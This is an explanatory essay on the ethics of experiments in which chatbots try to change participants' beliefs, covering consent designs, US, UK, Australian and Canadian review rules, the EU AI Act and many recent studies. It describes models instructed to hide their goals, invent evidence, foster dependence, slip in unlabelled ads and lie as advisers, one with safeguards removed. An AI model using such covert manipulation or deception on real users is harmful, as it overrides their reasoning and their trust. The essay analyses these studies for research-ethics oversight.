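# Ethics of experiments that expose people to harmful AI influence

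## What these experiments do to people, and the duties that apply

In experiments on harmful AI influence, volunteers talk to an AI system that tries to change what they believe, choose or feel, and researchers measure how far it succeeds. The system is usually a chatbot running on a large language model. Universities, AI companies and government institutes run these studies to help protect people who ask chatbots for advice about money, health and loneliness, since an operator whose interests differ from theirs could use the chatbot to influence them in harmful ways. To measure that risk on real people, researchers have to exert some of this influence themselves, and the ethics of the field concerns what they owe the participants.

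### One session, from recruitment to debriefing

For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly typical study with 1,035 adults in the US and the UK. They recruited on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research, and offered $12 an hour for a session of about twenty minutes. Volunteers read on the consent form that they would answer survey questions and have a short conversation with an AI assistant, which might involve "mild persuasive language". They also read that they could stop at any time and that the researchers would withhold some details until the end.

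Next she picks a question she might plausibly ask a chatbot, say the one about feeling lonely and having nobody to talk to. She fills in questionnaires on her income, personality, moral values and life goals, then uses a slider from 0 to 100 to rate her agreement with a related statement, in this case that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. She then talks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for five to ten exchanges. Participants are randomly assigned either a model instructed to act as an ordinary assistant or one given a hidden incentive, which may be benign or harmful. In her case, the harmful version is instructed to make her dependent on the chatbot. In some conditions, the model can also use the personality profile she supplied.

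Afterwards she moves the slider again and rates the assistant, including how manipulative she found it. The researchers then reveal the hidden incentive, ask her how wrong she thinks it is, and debrief her by explaining the whole study. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant would shift toward the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues last measured beliefs before revealing the incentive, so their data do not show whether the debriefing reversed any of these shifts.

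### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, including honest argument. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. In rational persuasion, by contrast, the goal is open and a person changes her mind only if the evidence survives her scrutiny. These definitions come from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024).

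In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) define manipulation differently, as covert influence in pursuit of hidden objectives. Under that definition, researchers who tell participants everything are no longer studying manipulation. Under the DeepMind definition, a guilt trip may still be manipulative even if researchers announce it beforehand. The DeepMind definition is better for judging experiments because it leaves open how much disclosure helps.

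A deception design is a study in which the researchers withhold or misstate something the participant would want to know. It is easy to confuse with false statements by the AI, but a study can have either one without the other. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories, but they were fairly open about the set-up. They told participants in the consent statement that information in the study might not be accurate, and they did not conceal that the conversation partner was an AI.

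Researchers can also conceal things from participants without the chatbot saying anything false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew that their partner was a chatbot but not which conversational strategies it was following; the researchers revealed these in stages during an interview at the end. Some studies combine concealment by the researchers with false statements by the chatbot. Sabour and colleagues presented their experiment to participants as research on personalised AI-assisted decisions, and one version of their agent used fabricated information in 3.9% of its replies on financial questions.

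The two problems need different remedies. Researchers need to correct any false claim made in the chat once it ends, but their own concealment affects whether the participant meaningfully agreed to the study.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done by manipulating someone, whether or not it succeeds, because it is an attempt to subvert the person's capacity to deliberate. They call it *pro tanto* harmful, meaning that it always counts against the act, though other reasons may outweigh it. Outcome harm is the damage done when the manipulation works and the resulting belief or action is against the person's interests. Manipulation that fails, or that leads to a choice that is good for the person, causes no outcome harm.

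Their data also show that more frequent use of manipulative tactics does not necessarily change more minds. In their experiments on public policy, they gave one group a chatbot explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics and another group a chatbot with only a covert goal. An automated judge found such tactics in 30.3% of the first chatbot's replies and 8.8% of the second's, but the two chatbots did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds. Appeals to guilt and fear were even associated with less belief change. A participant can therefore be exposed to a lot of manipulation without changing her opinions.

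This matters ethically because most of the protections researchers use act on outcomes. Making the stakes fictional and correcting false beliefs at the end prevents the damage, but by then the attempt to manipulate the participant's reasoning has already happened. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible, by which they mean harmful outcomes. If their own definition holds, though, many of the replies in that 30.3% did a small process harm to a real volunteer. The definition also applies to a researcher who misstates a study's purpose, even if the chatbot is honest, because deliberately causing a false belief is deception and therefore manipulation.

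This makes "nobody lost anything" an incomplete defence of the experiments, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A *pro tanto* harm can be slight, and a participant's prior agreement may reduce it further.

### What can happen to a participant

The most direct harmful outcome is a false belief that outlasts the session, the obvious danger when a chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues gave everyone who had faced such arguments a corrective debriefing, which also tries to reverse the false beliefs.

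These experiments can also lead people to make bad decisions. Sabour and colleagues asked 233 people to choose between one good option and three harmful ones, either for a purchase or for an emotional problem such as criticism at work. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases after talking to a manipulative agent, against 12.8% with a neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60% of cases with a manipulative agent, against 28% (according to the paper's results section) or 36% (according to its abstract) with a neutral one. The products were hypothetical, so nobody lost money. But the harmful options in the emotional scenarios included self-blame and withdrawal, and a participant with a similar problem could follow that advice in real life. At least three quarters of participants rated the manipulative agents as helpful,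 which suggests that few were wary of them.

Participants may also become distressed. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) warned people about discomfort, irritation and unease before showing them scenarios with manipulative chatbots, and let them skip any scenario, though nobody did. More serious incidents have occurred with software meant to help people. In *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone (2024) list hospital admission after distress linked to such tools as a possible serious event, and describe an eating-disorder helpline whose chatbot began recommending that callers limit their calories. They add that trials have recorded such events badly, so the small number of reports is weak evidence that harm is rare.

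Attachment is the harm least likely to result from a twenty-minute session. It becomes a serious concern in studies of companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing personal relationships, because participants may come to rely on a chatbot that the researchers will switch off.

These experiments can also make people lose trust. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), participants who saw a persuasive chatbot's instructions before talking to it rated it colder, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign that had supposedly deployed it, than participants who saw only a label identifying it as AI. Participants who learn in a debriefing that a university arranged the manipulation might well feel the same way about the university. Recruitment alone can do damage. Rennick-Egglestone, who belongs to a mental health support group, has seen members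 leave for good when researchers joined to advertise a study.

### The duties researchers owe

The usual starting point for these duties is *The Belmont Report* (1979), which set out three principles. A US national commission, created by Congress in 1974, wrote it with wartime experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee study in mind. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease progress.

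Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those whose capacity to do so is limited. The commission held that it is disrespectful to withhold information a person needs for a considered judgment "when there are no compelling reasons to do so". Manipulation research strains this principle in two ways, because the chatbot is used to influence the participant's judgment while the researchers limit the information she has to judge with. Every defence of a deceptive design depends on the exception for compelling reasons.

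Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm, maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. The commission recognized that this duty can conflict with itself, because avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and learning that may expose people to risk. The need to learn what is harmful is nearly the whole argument for experiments on harmful influence. The commission left the conflict to judgment and gave no formula for resolving it.

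Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission warned against choosing groups for their easy availability, their compromised position or their "manipulability", unless the choice relates directly to the problem under study. That exception applies widely in this field, because experiments on harmful AI influence often study manipulability itself. Paid online volunteers bear most of the burden in these experiments, largely because they are easily available and researchers can reach a thousand of them in a few days.

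The commission derived informed consent from the principle of respect for persons. Participants must receive the relevant information, understand it, and agree without coercion or undue influence. The commission allowed researchers to withhold information only if the omission is truly necessary to the research, it hides no risk that is more than minimal (roughly, beyond the risks of ordinary life), and there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. Researchers must also answer direct questions about the study truthfully. Chatbots can make this last rule hard to follow. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, instructed the model to conceal its persuasive goal. If a participant asks such a chatbot whether it is trying to change her mind, that is arguably a direct question about the study, and the reply is likely to be evasive.

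An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews a study before it begins. Under the commission's scheme, its members ask whether the research needs human participants at all, whether the researchers have cut the risks to those the research requires, and whether the expected benefit justifies the remaining risks. The boards in this field vary a good deal. The University of Hong Kong's committee approved Sabour and colleagues' experiment. DeepMind has an internal board chaired by independent academics. MIT's committee judged the conspiracy experiments exempt from most of the requirements of full review.

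### The central difficulty

The commission's conditions assume that researchers can tell when openness would ruin a study and when it would merely be inconvenient. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment measured how disclosure affected persuasion. In July 2026 they had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies. Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent AI label it rose by 13.1 points, a difference the researchers could treat as practically zero. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

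Full disclosure can remove about half of the effect that a researcher wants to measure, and the remaining half shows only how the chatbot influences people who have been warned. Anyone who wants to know what a covertly persuasive chatbot does to unsuspecting users therefore has a real reason not to disclose its purpose. But because half the effect survived full disclosure, an open study can still measure a good deal. Labelling the chatbot as an AI did not reduce the effect, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group could tell anyway. These results come from one model and one style of persuasion, on issues the researchers chose because people's views on them had proved movable. The warning also came immediately before the chat, and a line in a consent form might weaken the effect less.

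Protecting participants from outcome harm has a similar drawback. Shen and colleagues kept illegal activity and self-harm out of their scenarios, and concede that they may therefore underestimate manipulation when more is at stake. Sabour and colleagues used invented products and screened out people with health conditions, and they note that participants knew they were in an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues describe the trade-off in general terms, noting that their study does no real-world harm but is less realistic as a result.

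Safe experiments probably understate the danger for the most vulnerable users, but they could overstate it in other cases. People may give up a good option more easily when it is imaginary and nothing of theirs depends on it, in which case a figure like Sabour and colleagues' 60% would be too high for real purchases. Nobody can know the size or direction of the error without a study at real stakes, which the duty to avoid harm rules out.

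## How ethics boards classify the risk of studies with chatbots

An ethics board has to judge a study's risk before anyone takes part, and it first decides how closely to review the study. In the United States, the full board may meet to discuss a chatbot experiment, one experienced member may review it, or it may get hardly any review. The level of review depends on a few definitions that regulators settled in 2017 and 2018, several years before ChatGPT.

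### The American procedure

US ethics boards work under the Common Rule, a policy on human research shared by many federal departments and agencies. The current version appears in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Even agencies far from psychology, such as the Social Security Administration, have adopted its exemption for behavioural studies. The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. Many universities apply it to all their studies, but a company that tests a chatbot with its own money may have no legal duty to follow it.

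The board first asks whether the project is research on human subjects. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual from whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, so someone who chats with a persuasive chatbot for twenty minutes as part of a study is clearly a human subject. A language model simulating a user is not, because it isn't a living individual. Product tests are harder to classify. A company that tries two versions of a chatbot on its customers to see which keeps them talking longer may manipulate them as much as a researcher would, but if it only wants to improve the product, it can argue that it isn't seeking generalizable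 knowledge.

Research on human subjects may still be exempt from most of the rule's requirements if it fits a listed low-risk category. The relevant category for a persuasion experiment is "benign behavioral interventions", 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3). The category for surveys and interviews doesn't fit, because the researchers do something to the participants besides asking questions. Participants must be adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and the data collection, and the data may consist only of spoken or written responses (including data entry) or audiovisual recordings. A benign intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. The investigator must also have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in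 a noisy room, and dividing a small sum of money with someone else.

There is also a privacy condition, which researchers can meet by keeping the answers anonymous or by collecting nothing that would harm participants if it leaked. If the answers are both identifiable and sensitive, the board must do a limited review, which covers only privacy and confidentiality, so nobody has to examine what the chatbot will say to participants.

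A study that deceives participants about its nature or purposes loses the exemption unless they have agreed beforehand to be unaware of these or misled about them, which is called authorised deception. Because this condition covers only lies about the study, it doesn't clearly apply to a chatbot that lies about something else. A board concerned about such a chatbot has to rely on the requirement that the intervention be harmless.

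When a study isn't exempt, the board asks whether it poses more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life", or in routine physical or psychological examinations. If the study also uses only procedures on a list that HHS publishes, it is eligible for expedited review, in which the chair or one experienced member can approve it or require changes alone, but only the full board can reject it. A study approved this way normally needs no yearly review.

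The full board reviews everything else at a meeting. It has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are nonscientific and someone with no other tie to the institution, and a majority of those present must vote to approve the study. The criteria are the same as in expedited review, and they largely follow the Belmont Report on risk, benefit and the fair selection of participants. Where appropriate, members must also check that someone will monitor the data for signs of harm to participants.

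Under the Common Rule, ethics boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a risk of the study. This matters a good deal for persuasion research. If a study identifies the most effective way to make lonely people dependent on a chatbot, for example, the board should not count the chance that a company will use the finding on its customers.

### What counts as benign

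Whether a short chatbot experiment gets any ethical scrutiny in the US depends largely on whether it counts as "benign". In 2017 an advisory committee to the US health secretary approved a ten-question tool for deciding this, which HHS (2017) published. The tool is only advice, but its worked examples show which studies the committee thought should count as benign.

The committee took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. It accepted mild and passing discomfort, such as boredom or the stress of a timed test. In one example, nursing-home staff play music every night in the rooms of consenting patients and measure the patients' mood after two weeks. The committee considered this benign but not brief, so the study would not be exempt. By the same reasoning, a study in which people talk to a companion chatbot over several days cannot be exempt, even if the chatbot is pleasant.

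The example closest to manipulation research is a simulated dating app. College students agree to take part, knowing that the researchers are withholding some of the goals and methods. A member of the research team, posing as a prospective date, then rejects each of them. Despite this advance notice, the committee would refuse the exemption because the researchers aim to provoke an emotional response and many students would feel ashamed or humiliated. It expected the debriefing to cause some of this reaction.

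If that is right, a study in which a chatbot plays on a participant's loneliness shouldn't be exempt either, even if the chat lasts ten minutes, while one in which a chatbot argues for a change in tax policy probably should be. Many experiments on harmful influence fall between the two. The committee's examples give little help with a chatbot that is friendly throughout and quietly steers a participant, who may feel no discomfort, towards a bad decision.

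In the definition of "benign", only the condition about offence could cover process harm. The other conditions concern pain, damage or embarrassment, and a failed manipulation attempt may cause none of these, though a participant could still resent it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's hidden instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. A researcher who knows of that result has at least some reason to think that participants will object to covert persuasion once they learn about it.

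The requirement of no lasting impact is easier to test. In experiments comparing chatbots with expert human persuaders, researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later and found that about a seventh of the chatbots' effect on political attitudes remained. The remaining effect was about two points on a 100-point scale, which few boards would call a significant adverse impact. Boards might take a similar change in beliefs about medicine or money more seriously.

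Some universities are stricter than the federal rule. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) adds conditions for exempt studies that deceive people or tell them only part of the truth. The missing information must be unlikely to affect anyone's willingness to take part, researchers must still disclose the risks, and they may not mislead participants about anything that could upset them. The first condition would disqualify many manipulation studies from exemption. For example, a lonely volunteer might well decline if she knew beforehand that the assistant might try to make her dependent on it. The same experiment could therefore be exempt at one American university and need a board's approval at another.

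### How boards have classified real studies

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of their paper on conspiracy theories, reports that MIT's committee judged all four experiments exempt under a single protocol. There is a good case that the experiments met several of the conditions for exemption. The 3,996 participants were adults who had consented, they typed their answers, and the median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes.

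It is less clear whether the conversations were harmless. In three of the four experiments the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, and in the first they used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. A participant who left right after such a conversation could have left with a new false belief. The exemption therefore makes sense only if the corrective debriefing works, and the committee presumably had to assume this before the first experiment had tested it. Earlier studies had shown that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, so the assumption was reasonable but uncertain.

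In the fourth experiment, participants received the same intervention on paper but saw very different amounts of false information, a problem the exemption was never designed to handle. The researchers replaced GPT-4o with four newer models from different companies and gave them all the same instructions. When told to promote conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, and only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 88.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google also upgraded the Gemini model during data collection. Researchers must normally get the board's approval before changing a study under ordinary review, but exempt studies don't have that requirement. Few researchers would think of a vendor's upgrade as a change to their study anyway.

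Other short experiments have gone through much more review. Three bodies approved a series of trials in which chatbots argued about politics with 76,977 people in the UK: a departmental committee at Oxford, a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of AI), and the same MIT committee. Much like those in the conspiracy experiments, the participants were consenting adults talking to chatbots online, and the topics were arguably tamer. The trials probably got extra scrutiny more because several institutions were involved than because participants were in danger.

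Ethics boards pay closer attention to longer studies. In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 102 people in Australia chatted daily for a week with role-playing companions modelled on the most popular characters of the commercial service Character.ai, then spent a week without them. A Human Research Ethics Committee, the Australian form of a full ethics board, approved the protocol. The researchers excluded people with serious mental health conditions and had a registered clinical psychologist on the team. They report that no adverse events occurred.

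The ethics statement for one study of a companion chatbot lists discomfort from the interviews and mood surveys, loss of privacy, and the chance that the logs would capture distressing disclosures. These risks all come from observing people. The statement doesn't mention that a week with the companion could leave someone worse off, although the researchers ran the study partly to find that out. They concluded that vulnerable users got short-term relief and in some cases deteriorated afterwards. The evidence for deterioration is weak, as no group ended the fortnight with significantly more depressive symptoms than it had at the start. But nobody knew that when the committee approved the study, and a board that relies on the applicants' own list of risks can easily overlook those posed by the chatbot.

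### Company boards

Companies run some of the largest of these studies, and their own boards review them. DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC) supervised the nine experiments of Akbulut and colleagues with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Microsoft Research's institutional review board is registered with the US Office for Human Research Protections, but registration doesn't mean that any official has looked at a particular study.

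Microsoft's ethics board reviewed a study that was too long to qualify as brief. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) had 89 people talk to a commercial chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. They could, for example, discuss stress or health worries, or try to build a friendship with the chatbot. Another 60 people used the internet and AI as usual.

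One objection to a company board is that the company has a stake in the result. The Common Rule bars board members from reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest, but it doesn't stop an institution's board from reviewing research that matters to the institution. Universities have a milder form of the same problem, since they want grants and publications. DeepMind's stake is direct, because the manipulation results that Google published with its Gemini 3 model came from Akbulut and colleagues' methods. HuBREC's independent academic chair offers some protection, but publishing the board's decisions and reasons would be better, because outsiders could see what it had asked the researchers to change.

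### Other national systems

Several other countries where this research is done have no exact equivalent of the American exemption. The UK has no general statute on behavioural research, so universities run their own committees, largely under pressure from funders and professional bodies. The Economic and Social Research Council, a major funder, has treated deception as a sign of more than minimal risk. A British study with a cover story is therefore likely to get a fuller review than an American one in which participants agreed in advance to be deceived.

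Switzerland's Human Research Act covers only research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. An experiment on whether a chatbot can change someone's political views normally falls outside it, which leaves the matter to the university's own committee.

Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research sorts studies by the kind of burden they impose. An institution may use a lighter form of review if discomfort is the worst that participants can expect, but a study that risks actual harm needs review by a full committee. Australian boards therefore have to decide whether a false belief or an attachment to a chatbot is a harm. This may be as hard as deciding how dangerous daily life is, which the Australian standard doesn't require.

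Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement classifies a study's risk as minimal if it is no greater than the risk participants face in the aspects of their own everyday life that relate to the research. For a study of companion chatbots, that could mean comparing the study's risk with what companion users already face in daily use. Under the policy, boards also have special obligations to people who live with high levels of risk. Without these obligations, a study that exposes such people to high risk can count as minimal risk because their everyday risk is already high.

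### Whether persuasive chatbots belong to daily life

By mid-2024, Character.ai had more than 28 million monthly users and the companion app Replika had more than 30 million registered users, according to figures that Deng and colleagues cite. A researcher could argue that talking to an emotionally persuasive chatbot is now an ordinary activity, and that a study asking people to do it poses no more than minimal risk.

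The argument is strongest when participants already use companion chatbots. Under the Common Rule, boards consider only the risks that result from the research, and someone who would have used a similar chatbot anyway faces little additional risk. Deng and colleagues recruited only people who had used such chatbots before, so a board could reasonably have rated the study's risk somewhat lower.

It works much less well when the study changes how people use the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues measured the difference over five weeks, because their comparison group carried on using AI as usual. Feelings of attachment rose by about 61% in the group that had emotional conversations every day and by about 28% in the comparison group. The estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval for the gap runs from 2 to 64 percentage points), and reported dependence on AI didn't differ between the groups.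 Still, using ordinary commercial chatbots as the researchers asked raised attachment more than ordinary use did. The researchers had also favoured lonely people and infrequent AI users in choosing the sample, so for many participants a daily emotional conversation with a chatbot was very different from their normal life.

Experiments on harmful influence often use chatbots that differ from ordinary products. Few people encounter a chatbot in daily life that has had its safeguards removed or is explicitly allowed to fabricate evidence. A board told that "people talk to chatbots all the time" should ask which chatbots the study uses and what instructions they were given.

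Even if manipulative chatbots become common, it would still be wrong to relax the standard of review because of them. Most people with an email address receive attempts at fraud every week, but no board would accept that as a reason to approve a study that defrauded its participants. If the baseline for risk includes every widespread harm, researchers can carry out more manipulation under light review as commercial chatbots get worse, and the people most exposed to manipulation would get the least protection.

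Covert manipulation differs from the ordinary dangers that boards already accept, such as the traffic a participant faces on her way to a laboratory. People put up with traffic because they want to get somewhere, and governments work to make it safer. Someone who is covertly manipulated gets nothing in return and never agreed to the risk.

It makes more sense to read "daily life" as a fixed standard, meaning the risks of an ordinary life that is going reasonably well. People hear sales pitches and lose arguments with their friends, and a short chat with a one-sided but honest chatbot about tax policy is no riskier than that. A chatbot that exploits loneliness or invents medical facts exceeds that standard, no matter how many people encounter one. The drawback is that boards would have to decide which everyday risks are acceptable, and they will disagree. But a study that exceeds minimal risk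 can still go to the full board, whose members can ask whether the knowledge is worth the risk.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets a far higher threshold. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only if these practices cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". A twenty-minute experiment with fictional stakes will rarely come close to that threshold.

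Article 2 also excludes from the Act AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing on a system before its release, though not testing in real-world conditions. These exclusions most likely cover a chatbot that a university builds to argue with consenting volunteers, but probably not a company's test of a manipulative version of its product on unsuspecting customers. It is less clear whether they cover researchers who take a commercial model and instruct it to manipulate people, because the model itself had other purposes. Ethics boards may still have reason to refuse an experiment that the Act permits, since a great deal of harm falls short of "significant".

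The high threshold makes the ban difficult to study. To enforce it, a regulator has to show that significant harm occurred or was likely, and no board should let researchers cause such harm to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured outcomes well below the threshold and treated them as an indicator of the larger risk, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm across a society. That is plausible, but Article 5 also protects individuals from large harms, and an experiment limited to small effects can't show how often those would occur.

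## Consent that allows participants to be misled

Researchers who study covert influence can't tell participants everything beforehand. They differ a good deal in how much they leave out of the consent form and in whether they admit that anything is missing.

### How much participants know

Colorado College's guidance for its researchers places deceptive studies on a continuum from incomplete disclosure to active deception. Incomplete disclosure means that participants don't know all the research goals but haven't been misled. In active deception, researchers deliberately mislead participants by concealing facts or giving false information. The table lists the main consent designs available to researchers in this field, starting with one that involves no deception.

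| Design | What the participant knows | What stays hidden | Cost in validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The purpose, the chatbot's goal and its tactics | Nothing she would need | The study measures influence on people who are on their guard |
| General warning | Some of what she reads may be false | Which claims are false, and often why | She may doubt true claims as well |
| Concealed purpose | What she will do, and the known risks | What the researchers are measuring, or the chatbot's goal | Small, unless she guesses |
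| Authorised deception | The researchers may mislead her | What they will mislead her about | Suspicion, and some volunteers decline |
| Staged disclosure | A little at first, then more at set points | Less at each stage | Each revelation colours her later answers |
| False cover story | A purpose that is not the real one | The real purpose, and the fact that it differs | Smallest if she believes the story, but she may distrust later studies |

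How serious an omission is depends mostly on what the researchers leave out. A participant who doesn't know which two wordings they are comparing can still decide sensibly whether to take part. But if she doesn't know that the chatbot will try to make her dependent on it, she lacks the fact she would most want to know, even if everything the researchers told her was true. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* tells researchers that incomplete information, like misleading information, compromises a participant's ability to give fully informed consent.

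### What recent studies told their participants

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) recruited 179 people for what the consent form presented as a study of chatbot personalities. The study actually tested a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers. One group used a chatbot without ads, another got unlabelled ads, and a third got ads with a small notice on the screen. The system also inferred participants' demographics, interests and personalities from their messages and used these profiles to target the ads.

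Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Even with the notice, about half didn't spot any ads. Once they learned about the ads, participants found them manipulative and intrusive. In the debriefing, the researchers let people withdraw from the study and keep their full pay.

The researchers had a good reason not to mention advertising, because participants who expected ads would have looked for them. But they may not have needed to give a false topic. They could have told participants that the study involved using a chatbot and that they were withholding part of the study's purpose. Researchers can also use the consent form to warn participants that software will analyse their messages to build a profile of them, without revealing what the profile is for.

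In their ethics statement, Shen and colleagues described their study of hidden incentives as authorised deception. But volunteers knew only that some details were being withheld, not that they might be misled or that the assistant might work against their interests. The consent wording may satisfy the American exemption, but in substance the researchers concealed the study's purpose.

The consent form also described the conversation as being about a "fictional everyday scenario". But participants might ask these questions in real life, and someone who expects fiction may not realise that she is about to discuss her own loneliness.

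The clearest case of staged disclosure is *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, in which 22 adults chatted with a companion called Day over an average of 26 days. They knew from the consent form that the chatbot mimicked human behaviour and that other people might analyse their logs, but they didn't know it was following one of two strategies. It either pressed them on one topic or got "bored" and changed the subject, and for most participants the researchers switched strategies partway through.

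In a final interview, each participant first went through her chat history and picked out the moments that interested her. She then read anonymised excerpts from other people's chats. After that, the researchers showed her Day's profile of her, its stored memories and its goals for the conversations with her. This order let them record how she explained Day's behaviour before she knew the real explanation. The reveal made some participants feel more in control and left others disenchanted. Because no group knew the strategies from the start, the study can't show how much the secrecy changed the conversations.

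The second stage of the interview raises a separate issue about privacy. Participants had agreed that other people might see their data, and the researchers had told them to chat as if in a coffee shop where anyone could overhear. But participants didn't know that others in the study would read their chats. The researchers had a reasonable aim, which was to avoid biasing them, but they withheld information about privacy as well as about the chatbot's strategy.

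### The case for authorised deception

The idea of authorised deception is much older than these experiments. In *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, Wendler (1996) began with a disagreement between ethicists, who thought deception unacceptable, and researchers, who thought it necessary for some kinds of research. He proposed that researchers tell people before they enrol that the study uses deception, which he called "second order consent". Participants can then agree to be deceived without learning the details that would spoil the deception. He focused on cases where researchers deceive people for the good of science or medicine, with no expected benefit to them. Nearly all experiments on harmful AI influence are of this kind.

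The main argument for the proposal is that it gives people a real choice. Anyone who strongly dislikes being deceived can decline to take part, and researchers don't have to hide the possibility of deception. Advance notice also reaches people who leave before they can be debriefed. As *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out, online participants can leave by closing the browser window, after which researchers can no longer debrief them or offer to delete their data.

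Amy Davis, writing for research ethics professionals, gives placebo-controlled trials as an example of authorised deception. The comparison makes the idea look easier than it is, because a patient in an ordinary placebo trial knows exactly which fact she is missing, which is whether her pill contains the drug. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) discusses a closer parallel, the "balanced placebo design". Researchers give some people a drug and others a placebo, then tell half of each group the truth and the other half the opposite. This separates the effect of the drug from the effect of expecting it, but it requires lying to two of the four resulting groups.

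A participant who agrees to be misled has to trust that she could accept what the researchers are hiding. She can't check this herself, so an ethics board has to do it for her.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues came closer to Wendler's proposal than Shen and colleagues did. They told participants on the consent form that some deception was necessary and that a full debriefing would follow. In their first experiment, psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with "an advisor" and answered again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and authorised to lie.

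The researchers also told the model that the user had "signed a waiver" and knew it might be lying. This overstated what participants had agreed to in the consent form. They knew that the study involved some deception and that the adviser might not always be correct, but they didn't know that it had instructions to mislead them. Such a statement may make a model more willing to lie, but it doesn't benefit the participant.

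The experiment is still fairly easy to defend because the false beliefs were about things like floating canoes and helium balloons, and each student received a list of her questions with the correct answers at the end. The same vague notice would be much harder to defend in a study of medical advice.

### The psychologists' rule

Psychologists have a less demanding rule, Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which doesn't require any advance notice of deception. Radford University's *Deception in Research* (2024) applies the standard's three conditions to researchers generally.

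Researchers may deceive people only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Under this rule, they should have to say which research question requires deception. For example, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot still persuaded people after full disclosure, so deception is hard to justify in a study that only tests whether a chatbot can change minds at all.

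The second condition forbids deceiving people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. It would rule out using a cover story to test a chatbot built to make people despair. It doesn't mention false beliefs, bad decisions or attachment, and a chatbot may persuade a participant to rely on it while she is quite happy.

The third condition requires researchers to explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when participants finish and at the latest when data collection ends, and to let them withdraw their data. Waiting until data collection ends is too late for many manipulation studies. If collection takes two months, a participant could act on false financial advice for weeks before anyone corrects it, so a board should require an explanation at the end of each participant's session.

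### Whether a warning spoils the results

Researchers who prefer a cover story usually worry that a warning will make participants suspicious. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the notice didn't make people immune to persuasion. In the final conversation, about a question on which the student had been unsure, the adviser persuaded the student 79% of the time, against about 40% expected by chance. An adviser that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded students of a false answer 96% of the time, though there were only 24 such cases. An adviser that had been wrong in all four still succeeded in 61% of final conversations, even though students had received the correct answer after each earlier conversation.

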